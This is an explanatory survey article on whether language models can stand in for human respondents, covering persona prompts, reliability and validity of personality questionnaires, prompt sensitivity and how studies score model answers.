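# Can language models stand in for people? Personality tests, cognitive biases, emotions and caricature in simulated humans

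## What does it mean to give a psychological test to a language model?

Psychological tests ask many people the same questions and turn the answers into scores for things that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or how much a person values tradition. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want to describe the models. Others want the models to answer in place of people, because a simulated survey takes minutes and costs very little. Researchers disagree about whether a model's scores mean the same thing as a person's.

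A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A questionnaire item therefore has to be given to the model as text. *Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022), one of the earliest studies, used the Human Values Scale of the European Social Survey on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt began with instructions to read some short descriptions of people and rate how much each person was "like you", from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not like me at all). Then came a description: "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to them." The prompt ended with the word "Response" and a colon. GPT-3 continued with a 3, "somewhat like me".

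That prompt did not indicate whom the model should answer as. Suppose a researcher adds one sentence at the top: "You are a retired farmer who has lived in the same village for seventy years." The item and the scale stay the same, but the model now computes its next token from text that includes the farmer, so the probabilities of the six digits can shift. The added sentence is a persona prompt. A model prompted to answer as a person would is a simulated respondent, and a model without a persona prompt is the default model.

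People who test the default model want to learn about the model. One recent study, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), tested nine models on seven instruments, with five administrations per model in each of two languages, Chinese and English. It leaves aside whether models have human-like personalities and looks for response profiles that are reproducible and specific to each model. People who write persona prompts usually want to learn about humans. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) define such simulation as generating data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects, and they distinguish it from using social science methods to understand models. If the default GPT-3 scores unlike any human group, the result may still be an accurate description of GPT-3, but if a simulated farmer answers unlike real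 farmers, the simulation is wrong even if its answers are consistent.

### The first studies

Miotto and colleagues asked who GPT-3 would be if it were a person. Besides the values scale, they gave it a 60-item personality questionnaire, the HEXACO, and asked for its age and gender. Across all their settings, the average age it gave was 27.5, it answered "female" about two thirds of the time, and its personality scores were close to those of human samples. They hoped that models might one day serve as an imperfect stand-in for human verbal behaviour early in a research project, and thought that researchers should first find out what the models were like.

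Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, used GPT-3 as a stand-in for survey participants. They thought the model contained many slants, one for each kind of person in its training text, rather than the single fixed slant that critics had described. They also thought the right prompt would select among these slants. They took thousands of real participants in American surveys and wrote each one a short first-person backstory, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." The resulting "silicon sample" also helps with the problem that internet text over-represents some groups, because the model supplies only P(V|B), the chance of a vote V given a background B, and a representative survey supplies P(B), the mix of backgrounds.

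Whether a silicon sample can stand in for people depends on what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in the model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from people's, and should be able to infer the respondent's background from an answer. Answers should follow naturally from the prompt, and the relationships among answers should match those in human data. The match was close for voting. Simulated respondents had a 0.391 probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 0.404 for the survey's real respondents, and the correlation between simulated and reported votes was at least 0.90 in each of three elections. Among people with no party leaning, however, the correlation was only 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues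 did not claim that GPT-3 could reproduce a specific individual.

Surveys may be especially easy for language models to simulate, since the internet is full of text linking demographics to politics. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated behavioural experiments instead, identifying each participant only by a title and a surname. In their version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave every electric shock up to the last, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants. The simulations were less realistic on general knowledge questions. People guess badly at the melting point of aluminium, but most participants simulated with the newer models gave exactly the right figure. Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion.

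Economic theory has long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an idealised rational agent. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposes a counterpart, *Homo silicus*, a language model that the researcher gives preferences and information and then observes. In one scenario, taken from a 1986 study, a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the study's respondents found this unfair or very unfair. A later revision of the paper, with newer models, gives GPT-4 six political personas, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and four new prices. GPT-4 judged the price rises more harshly when it had a left-wing persona and when the rises were larger.

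All four groups saw the method as a cheap way to try out studies before running them on people, but they differ on how much more it can do. Horton and colleagues say that simulated results still need confirmation with real people. Argyle and colleagues expected that once researchers had shown that a model matched human responses in some domain, they could use it there even without human data. The results since then are uneven. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed findings, and a European survey simulation in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages rose from −0.03 to 0.52 when the prompt named the country.

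### Reliability

Most personality questionnaires consist of Likert items, each a statement with a row of ordered options, typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One item from the HEXACO questionnaire is "I sometimes feel that I am a worthless person." The HEXACO has ten items for each of its six dimensions. To score a person on a dimension, the scorer reverses the answers to items on which agreement indicates less of the trait, then combines all ten answers. A standard set of items scored together in this way is called a psychometric scale.

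Ten items are better than one because any single answer is partly an accident. Classical test theory puts this as

observed score = true score + error.

The true score is the average that the respondent would reach over endless repetitions of the test, and the error is whatever pushes one particular score away from it. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. Nobody can see a true score, so researchers estimate reliability from consistency: across repetitions, across equivalent versions of the test, or across the items of a single sitting. For consistency across items the usual figure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, with k items and an average correlation r between pairs of items,

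α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81, which most psychologists would accept. Twenty such items give 0.90. When items are added up, what they have in common accumulates and their separate errors partly cancel, so a long scale can have a high alpha even though its items correlate only modestly.

A high alpha doesn't show why the items agree. Ten rewordings of a single sentence would produce an alpha near 1 but measure little beyond the reaction to that sentence. A response bias, such as a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the item, can also make answers correlate. Miotto and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that GPT-3's training text included the questionnaires and papers describing what a normal profile looks like. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*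 (2023) therefore rejects the inference that a model has a trait because its answers are consistent.

Calculating a correlation between test items requires respondents who differ, so a researcher testing a language model has to decide what will serve as those respondents. Miotto and colleagues first sent GPT-3 each item in a separate request, repeating this a hundred times at most settings. Nothing tied one answer to the next, and the correlations between values were low. The importance of achievement and the importance of power correlated at 0.17, compared with 0.98 in human data. When the researchers left the earlier items and answers in the prompt, as a human would remember them, this correlation rose to 0.92. But the correlation between valuing stimulation and valuing universalism (concern for the welfare of all) went to −0.94, compared with 0.28 in humans. The answers had become far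 more consistent with one another but still did not follow the human pattern. Because this consistency depended on the earlier items and answers in the prompt, it is weak evidence of a lasting disposition.

### Validity

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, and psychologists collect several kinds of evidence for this. A scale for extraversion has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of extraversion, and discriminant validity if they do not correlate with traits that should be separate, such as honesty. It has predictive validity if high scorers later behave as extraverts should, for instance by talking more in a group of strangers. When the behaviour is from ordinary life rather than a laboratory task, the usual term is ecological validity. Construct validity, the broadest of these, is all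 the evidence, taken together, that an unobserved trait such as extraversion exists and causes the scores.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human tests lose this support when the test-taker is a language model. Test makers write items for a defined population, say English-speaking adults, give them to a sample, and estimate how strongly each item reflects the trait. In the simplest version the answer to item *i* is

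Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ the item's loading (how much the answer moves when the trait moves), αᵢ a constant for that item (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha) and εᵢ noise. The loadings come from people. A model that takes the test gets a score anyway, much as a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might display a number. Before anyone compares the two scores, Sühr and colleagues want evidence of measurement invariance: at the same level of the trait, members of both groups should have the same distribution of answers. Psychologists check this when they carry a test from one human population to another.

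Average scores that look human are also weak evidence that a language model has a personality. Human averages on a five-point scale tend to be near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A respondent that picks the same option every time also scores near the middle if half the items are reverse-scored. GPT-3's six HEXACO averages were in a similar range, from 3.05 to 3.75.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and build new ones. That seems stronger than the argument requires. A researcher can keep the old items but stop interpreting the score as if it were a person's, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* does, and then ask whether the profile is stable and predicts anything about the model. The case for requiring invariance is stronger for simulated people, because their scores are meant to be interpreted as human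 scores. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, against this requirement. With loose, generic persona descriptions, GPT-4's answers had measurement properties fairly close to those of human answers. When the prompts used the demographics of actual people, both models' answers had poor measurement properties.

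### Reading an answer

GPT-3 answered the creativity item by writing a digit. Researchers can also skip the writing and read the probabilities. For a prompt *s* and permitted answers c₁ to cₖ, Aher and colleagues compute

pᵢ = p(cᵢ | s) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(cⱼ | s) over all the permitted answers. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6, "reject" 0.2 and everything else 0.2, then Z is 0.8 and the reading is 75% accept. One query does the work of a great many repetitions. Z is worth watching in its own right, since a low value means that the model would mostly have written something else. Aher and colleagues reworded their prompts until Z was close to 1, and only then looked at results.

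*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for questionnaire studies, groups current methods of getting a model's answers into three types: reading token probabilities, forcing the model to write one of the listed options, and letting it write freely before a second step classifies the text. *Look at the Text* (2024) recounts that early models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, which made probabilities the natural choice. But *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that reading probabilities requires each option to have its own token, and that many providers return only the few most probable tokens, so an option's probability may be missing.

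Different ways of reading a model's answer can also contradict each other. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 opinion questions to six chat models and compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and the rate fell to 13% for the largest. Often the model opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure" or declined to answer. These are 2023 models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones, but a study that reports scores and not how it read the answers leaves out part of its method.

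"Sure" and the refusals come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of human text. Horton and colleagues think that it learns about people both from text in which they bargain, complain and make choices, and from published social science that describes this behaviour. Learning from social science also means that a model may recite a famous result it has memorised. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on instructions and on people's ratings of its replies, until it behaves as a helpful assistant.

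That second stage makes persona prompts easier to use, since the model now follows the prompt, but it also makes the answers more like the assistant's. Anthis and colleagues list the problems for simulation: less variety, excessive agreement with the user, and a positive, accommodating manner that typical people lack. Aher and colleagues suspect that the same stage made their simulated participants hyper-accurate, because the earlier models did not show the effect.

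### A model, a run or a persona

When a psychologist tests 100 people, each person is a subject, but researchers have not settled what counts as a subject when they test a language model. Sühr and colleagues put this question first among the field's open problems.

One option is to treat each model as an individual. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words, five times each, on qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. They split each rating into a part that all the models share for that word, the model's overall tendency to rate high or low, its particular reaction to that word, and noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. A model's deviations on one quality also predicted its own deviations on other qualities better than they predicted other models' deviations. So models differ from one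 another in stable ways, at least when they judge single words.

Another way is to count each run, meaning each fresh draw of answers from the same prompt, as a test subject. Miotto and colleagues came close to this when they asked "Are there multiple GPT-3s?" They varied the temperature, the setting that controls how evenly the model chooses among possible next tokens. At zero, GPT-3 always gave its age as 33, and at the highest setting they used, its answers ranged from 13 to 75. Yet within any one setting its personality scores varied much less than those of human samples, and Miotto and colleagues leaned towards treating each temperature as one test subject. In a silicon sample, the unit is the persona, with one for each real participant. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, warn that different personas do not guarantee different behaviour,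 and describe current models as tending towards an "average persona".

The choice of what counts as an individual changes what the statistics mean. In the classical model, differences between individuals reflect their true scores, and differences between repeated measurements of one individual are error. The snow-shovel simulation has 100 GPT-4 answers for each combination of political view and price, and in about half of the combinations all 100 are identical. If the persona is the individual, the researchers measured one conservative or one socialist 100 times with hardly any error. If each run is a separate individual, they questioned 100 people who all gave the same answer.

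## Do the answers survive a change in the prompt?

The 100 identical answers in the snow-shovel simulation came from 100 copies of one prompt. They show that GPT-4 answers that prompt consistently, but not that it would make the same judgement if the prompt described the same shop in different words. The same uncertainty applies to a questionnaire item, because a researcher could have worded the instruction, the option labels or the persona around it differently.

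Such a test must therefore meet two requirements. First, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning should not change the answers. If it does, the change is a prompt artifact, and the score partly measures the researcher's choice of words. Second, changing the prompt's meaning should change the answers, and when the model stands in for people, it should change them about as much as it changes people's answers. A model can meet either requirement and fail the other. For example, a model that chose option 3 whatever the prompt contained would meet the first perfectly but would be useless because it failed the second.

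### Changes that keep the meaning

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early, broad check in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*. They asked 17 models whether they agreed, yes or no, with each of 693 statements from 39 questionnaires. Then they altered details of the prompt, such as the number of spaces after a colon, or replaced the closing word "Answer" with "Response". With a single space after the colon, Falcon-7B went from always giving a valid answer to never giving one. GPT-4 kept its answer in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the change. A 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 kept only 33% of its answers when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon.

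Those figures show that answers change with the prompt, but not whether the change is large compared with the differences the test is meant to detect. If two personas differ by three scale points, a shift of a tenth of a point caused by rewording the prompt hardly matters. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured both the shifts and the differences between personas. They used five personas that differ in substance, such as Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and do-it-yourself projects. They then wrote five versions, meant to be equivalent, of each of four other parts of the prompt: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item and the option symbols. For example, the item "Is talkative" also appears as "Is often chatting", and the options run from 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e or x1 to x5. Combining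 the personas with all these versions gives 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for each questionnaire item, or 625 for each persona.

Schwager and colleagues tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, which covers five broad personality traits, and the 27 items of the Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. For each prompt, they read the probability each model gave to each of the five options.

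To compare two such sets of probabilities they used the 1-Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it travels. Suppose one prompt puts 20% on option 3, 60% on option 4 and 20% on option 5, and an equivalent prompt puts 50% on option 3 and 50% on option 4. The cheapest way from the first to the second is to move 20% from option 5 to option 4 and 30% from option 4 to option 3. The distance is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, or half a scale step. For five ordered options the general formula is

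W₁(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 4,

where F(k) is the probability of option k or any lower option. Moving probability from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" therefore costs four times as much as moving it from "agree" to "strongly agree", while a measure that ignored the order of the options would treat the two moves alike.

For every persona and item, Schwager and colleagues averaged this distance over all pairs of the 625 equivalent prompts. On the Big Five Inventory, the averages ranged from 0.50 for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B, and on the Short Dark Triad from 0.52 to 1.06. So if two researchers independently chose prompts from this set for the same persona and item, their distributions would on average differ by about half a step to a full step, depending on the model.

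In most of the models, changing only the task instruction or only the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording only the persona or only the item. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and the Llama models to the symbols.

Stability improved with size in two of the four model families. In Qwen3, the average distance on the Big Five Inventory fell from 1.05 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.58 at 14 billion, and nearly all of that drop occurred by 4 billion. In Llama, it fell from 0.82 to 0.58. In Ministral and Gemma, the larger models were less stable than the smallest. The persona also had more influence on larger models, and almost none on the smallest. Some small models barely responded to a rewording of the persona only because they barely responded to the persona at all.

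The last step was to compare the artifacts with the effect of the persona. For each part of the prompt, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation disappears when one compares only prompts that share the same version of that part. That gives each part a share of explained variation, R². The artifact share is then

artifact share = (sum of R² for the four irrelevant parts) / (that sum + R² for the persona).

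If the persona explains 20% of the variation and the four other parts together explain 30%, the artifact share is 30/50, or 60%. The remaining half of the variation comes from particular combinations of parts and is not counted in the ratio. Even among the 14-billion-parameter models, some Big Five items had an artifact share above 50%. In most models, the median Short Dark Triad item had a share between 80% and 100%.

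The displacements are firmer evidence than the artifact shares. The shares compare four sources of artifact with a single target, the effect of the persona, which can only be as strong as the persona descriptions make it. Antonia's yoga and photography don't indicate whether she would manipulate a colleague, so a low persona effect on the Dark Triad is partly due to the descriptions, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the "equivalent" versions are also loose. In the original description Antonia sometimes puts off her financial reviews, while one rewording gives her "financial struggles". But the rewordings had the smallest effects, so loose paraphrasing cannot explain the main result. Replacing the answer labels 1–5 with A–E gives no hint about the trait being measured, but the instructions are a little more doubtful, because one of the five includes a sample question about enjoying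 time with others, which hints at extraversion.

The study has three other limits. Its largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems have. It had no human control group, so it cannot show how much people's answers would have changed across the same 625 forms. It also took the answers from token probabilities rather than from text the models wrote.

### Larger models, question order and reasoning

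Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave the same two questionnaires to much larger models and scored the written answers. They tested open models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters and, in one experiment, two Claude models. In the main experiment, they asked the questions one at a time in 250 random orders and kept the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. They set the temperature to zero so that differences between runs would come from the order rather than random sampling. They measured the standard deviation of the answers to each question across the 250 runs.

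This deviation shrank as the models grew, but it stayed above 0.3 on the five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. A deviation of 0.3 is weak evidence for that, because a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3 and would still give a usable score. Tosato and colleagues also point out that the larger models had more extreme trait scores than people typically do. Answers near the end of the scale have less room to vary, which makes the larger models' stability less impressive.

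Changing the order of the questions is a useful test because earlier research found that people's scores stayed stable when the order changed. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing models' personalities in context, uses that finding as its benchmark. In its experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo also kept stable profiles, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when questions on the same trait were grouped together.

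Tosato and colleagues also tried several things that might have steadied the answers:

- Reasoning made the answers more variable. This held both for models that wrote out their reasoning compared with versions that did not, and for OpenAI's open models at higher reasoning effort. Yet in most of the models where they could check, the probabilities of the chosen answers rose. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, so some of the variability is sampling noise, and a long chain of reasoning gives that noise more places to enter.
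- Keeping the conversation history made the four models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less so.
- A Buddhist-monk persona reduced variability compared with a plain assistant persona, and a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia increased it.
- Rewriting the items to suit a language model made no difference to variability. "Is depressed, blue", for example, became "Focuses on negative aspects". So the instability does not come simply from asking a program about moods and social life.

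Paraphrasing the questions made the answers more variable in the models above 50 billion parameters, but not reliably in the smaller ones. Two paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, and people may also answer them differently, so more sensitivity to wording is not always a defect. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* by having 150 people answer both original and rephrased items. Most of their 17 models were as consistent as the people, though reversing the answer options cut one model's consistency to 0.19.

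### Is the instability only in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from how researchers score the answers. If a model gives the same answer to two versions of a question but phrases it differently, a rigid scoring rule can mark one of the answers wrong. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions that have right answers. They scored the responses by conventional rules and then by asking another language model whether each one matched the correct answer.

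The scoring method made a large difference in some cases. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when its answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. With the second model as judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The ranking of the models also became much more stable.

Individual answers can still change with the prompt when overall accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues had people score the responses to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 responses were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, correctness changed with the template even with human scoring. Such changes can cancel out in an accuracy score, but a personality test uses the individual answers as its data, and no right answer constrains them.

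Hua and colleagues tested no questionnaires. The most direct check on whether their argument extends to questionnaires comes from *Survey Response Generation*, which simulated respondents to political surveys. It presented the options with or without letters and in original or reversed order, giving four equivalent formats, and measured agreement between them with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was only 0.27 when the answers came from first-token probabilities. It rose to 0.74 when the model had to write one of the listed options, and to 0.76 when it wrote freely and a second step classified the text. The argument therefore largely holds for surveys when the models are large, but the same two methods reached only about 0.5 at 7 to 8 billion parameters and about 0.2 at 1 to 3 billion.

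This weakens some earlier evidence. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave a US census survey to 43 models and found that the order and labels of the options governed the answers, with models tending to choose whichever option was labelled A. The study used the first-token method. Schwager and colleagues in effect did too, and nobody knows how much of the half-step displacement they found would also appear in written answers. Poor compliance with the answer format doesn't fully explain these effects, because Qwen3-8B put 99.9% of its probability on the permitted options and its answers still moved by 0.63 of a step between equivalent prompts.

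*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) applied the same prompt changes to three sets of questions with right answers and three sets about opinions or values. It tested four model families, and all the models had to select one labelled option at temperature zero. The paper measures consistency as the share of prompt versions that produce the most common answer to a question.

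| Type of change | Questions with right answers | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and formatting | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| All seven types | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The opinion questions were less stable, and the gap was much wider when the layout changed than when words were replaced with synonyms. The overall averages include a very low figure for shuffled options, which is hard to interpret because Kamal and colleagues may have counted a changed letter as a changed answer. They describe converting substituted labels back to the originals, but don't describe doing this for shuffled options. Without the shuffled options, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86. The gap remains, and scoring is unlikely to explain it because both kinds of question used the same answer format.

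The most favourable recent result comes from *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings that tested models including Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. Reversing the options on its agreement scale moved the mean score by just 0.03. This average over models and items could hide changes in opposite directions, but the small-model studies found much less stable answers. When researchers score the written answers of a large recent model, the average score looks close to meeting the first requirement. Researchers still have to check small models and single items.

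### Changes that alter the meaning

A more stable answer is an improvement only if the model still responds to the question's meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with moral scenarios. Earlier work had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and human ratings of 464 such scenarios. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of them to alter the meaning while keeping the text nearly the same. For example, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to end with "to shave him". Some rewordings reversed the moral point and others only weakened it.

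The researchers randomly assigned 374 people to the original or the reworded set and had them rate each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times each. People and models received the same instructions, which included a note that odd wordings were not errors. One of the models was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments.

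For the elder's beard, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35), while GPT-4o-mini gave the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81. The results over all 30 scenarios were:

| Raters | Correlation, original with reworded | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
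|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

A high correlation between original and reworded ratings is a bad sign here, because it means the ratings changed little even though the meaning did. All four models looked like nearly perfect substitutes for people on the original scenarios, but their agreement with people fell sharply once the text departed from scenarios that might have been in their training data. Centaur's extra training on human responses made almost no difference.

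Schröder and colleagues explain this by how language models generalise. Models are trained on tokens, so they should treat similar sequences of tokens similarly, whether or not the meanings are similar. GPT-4o-mini's ratings fit this explanation very well, but Llama's and Centaur's fit it less well. When the wording changed, Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved more than half as far as people's. The correlations between their ratings of the original and reworded versions also did not differ significantly from the human correlation of 0.54, after correction for multiple comparisons. Their ratings did still move differently from people's, because separate regression lines for people and models fitted the data better than a shared line.

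The human ratings don't perfectly reflect the scenarios' meaning either. People gave a rating of 1.76, on the ethical side, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", perhaps because many of them read "across". A good simulation would have to reproduce that mistake. Also, none of the four models is built on anything newer than mid-2024, and stronger models may well distinguish shaving from shaming. Still, the experiment shows that a high correlation on published materials doesn't establish a general ability to replace participants, because the correlation fell from 0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.53 on the reworded ones.

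The objection from Hua and colleagues has little force here, because the models gave numerical ratings and more lenient scoring could not turn −3.82 into 0.48. Averaging over many equivalent prompts, which Schwager and colleagues suggest to remove artifacts, would not help either. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of the shaved elder were consistent, with a standard deviation of only 0.17, but more than four points away from the human average.

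Shu and colleagues tested a simpler change of meaning, negation. A respondent who agrees with a statement should disagree with its opposite, but 10 of the 15 models reversed their answers no more reliably than chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the five that did better. Adding a persona lowered this consistency on average, and so did adding only the sentence "You are a normal person". Some models had looked steady under harmless changes partly because they tended to say yes to everything, a response bias that stability checks alone cannot detect.

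Even the first requirement needs amending for simulated respondents, because people react to some changes that make no logical difference. For example, they favour options near the top of a written list and answer differently when a question says "forbid" instead of "not allow". In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on five changes that survey research has shown to affect people's answers and three kinds of scrambled spelling that it has shown not to. They drew 50 answers to each question.

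None of the models followed the human pattern on all five changes that move people's answers, and all of them changed their answers significantly under misspellings. For anyone choosing a model, the most useful comparison is between Llama 2 and its chat versions, which had extra training on human ratings. The chat versions mostly responded less to the changes that move people, and they responded more to misspellings in 23 of 29 comparisons, by 81% on average. The extra training made the models easier to question but less like human respondents on both kinds of change. These are 2023 models, and the figures may not hold for later ones.

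## Do questionnaire scores measure a trait or a habit of answering?

A habit of saying yes can make a model's answers both stable and consistent, so neither property is enough to show that a score reflects a trait. Several research groups have still argued that scores do reflect traits, based on the methods psychologists use to validate questionnaires for people.

### The case for measurement

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the most thorough attempt, with 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They simulated 1,250 respondents by combining each of 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of an animal-shelter worker whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli, with five ways of introducing the questionnaire item and five ways of presenting the options. They put each item in a separate prompt and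 took the most probable option as the answer.

Every simulated respondent completed the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory, two questionnaires on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Serapio-García and colleagues tested convergent validity by correlating the two scores for the same trait. They tested discriminant validity by calculating how far that correlation exceeded the correlations with the other four traits, and required an average gap of at least 0.40. They also gave 11 further tests to check, for example, whether extraverted respondents reported more positive moods and agreeable ones less aggression, as extraverted and agreeable people do.

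| Model | Instruction tuning | Same trait on both questionnaires | Gap to other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference, and size helped among the tuned models. Flan-PaLM 62B's reliability figures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, while its untuned counterpart's alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Prompts that described a respondent with adjectives at nine strengths, up to "extremely", moved Flan-PaLM 540B's median scores by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. The scores also correlated with the personality expressed in social media posts that the models wrote under the same prompts.

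This is good evidence that a large instruction-tuned model can keep a described character consistent across several hundred separate questions. But all the variation came from the prompts, so the correlations are not evidence about GPT-4o without a persona. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because it contains only 50 characters, each tested with 25 prompt wordings.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, created variation in models' answers without using personas. They gave four models a 13-item consumer survey on whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful, whether they are easy to use and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. For each run, the researchers wrote a randomly chosen item and a random answer from 1 to 7 into the prompt. The model then answered the remaining items in random order, with all the earlier answers in view.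 They did this 500 times per model and gave the same survey to 248 people.

GPT-4o's alphas ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for people. Usefulness and ease of use together explained 44.3% of the variation in its purchase intentions, compared with 59.9% in people's. Li and colleagues conclude that the models generally met the criteria for validity. But in people, ease of use influenced purchase intention much more than usefulness did (path coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22), while in all four models usefulness had more influence. Li and colleagues still counted this as agreement with the human data because all the coefficients were positive and significant.

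The larger problem is that agreement means a more favourable view on all 13 items. If a random first answer of 7 makes the model more likely to give high answers afterwards, the items will correlate whatever they are about. This can't be the whole explanation, because items on the same topic correlated more strongly than items on different topics. But we can't tell from this design how much of the high alpha comes from the topic and how much from the model following its own earlier answers.

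*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* tested whether a classifier could tell which of nine models had completed a set of questionnaires. After training on answers from other administrations of the questionnaires, the classifier identified the right model from its answers alone about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones, it was up to 78% accurate.

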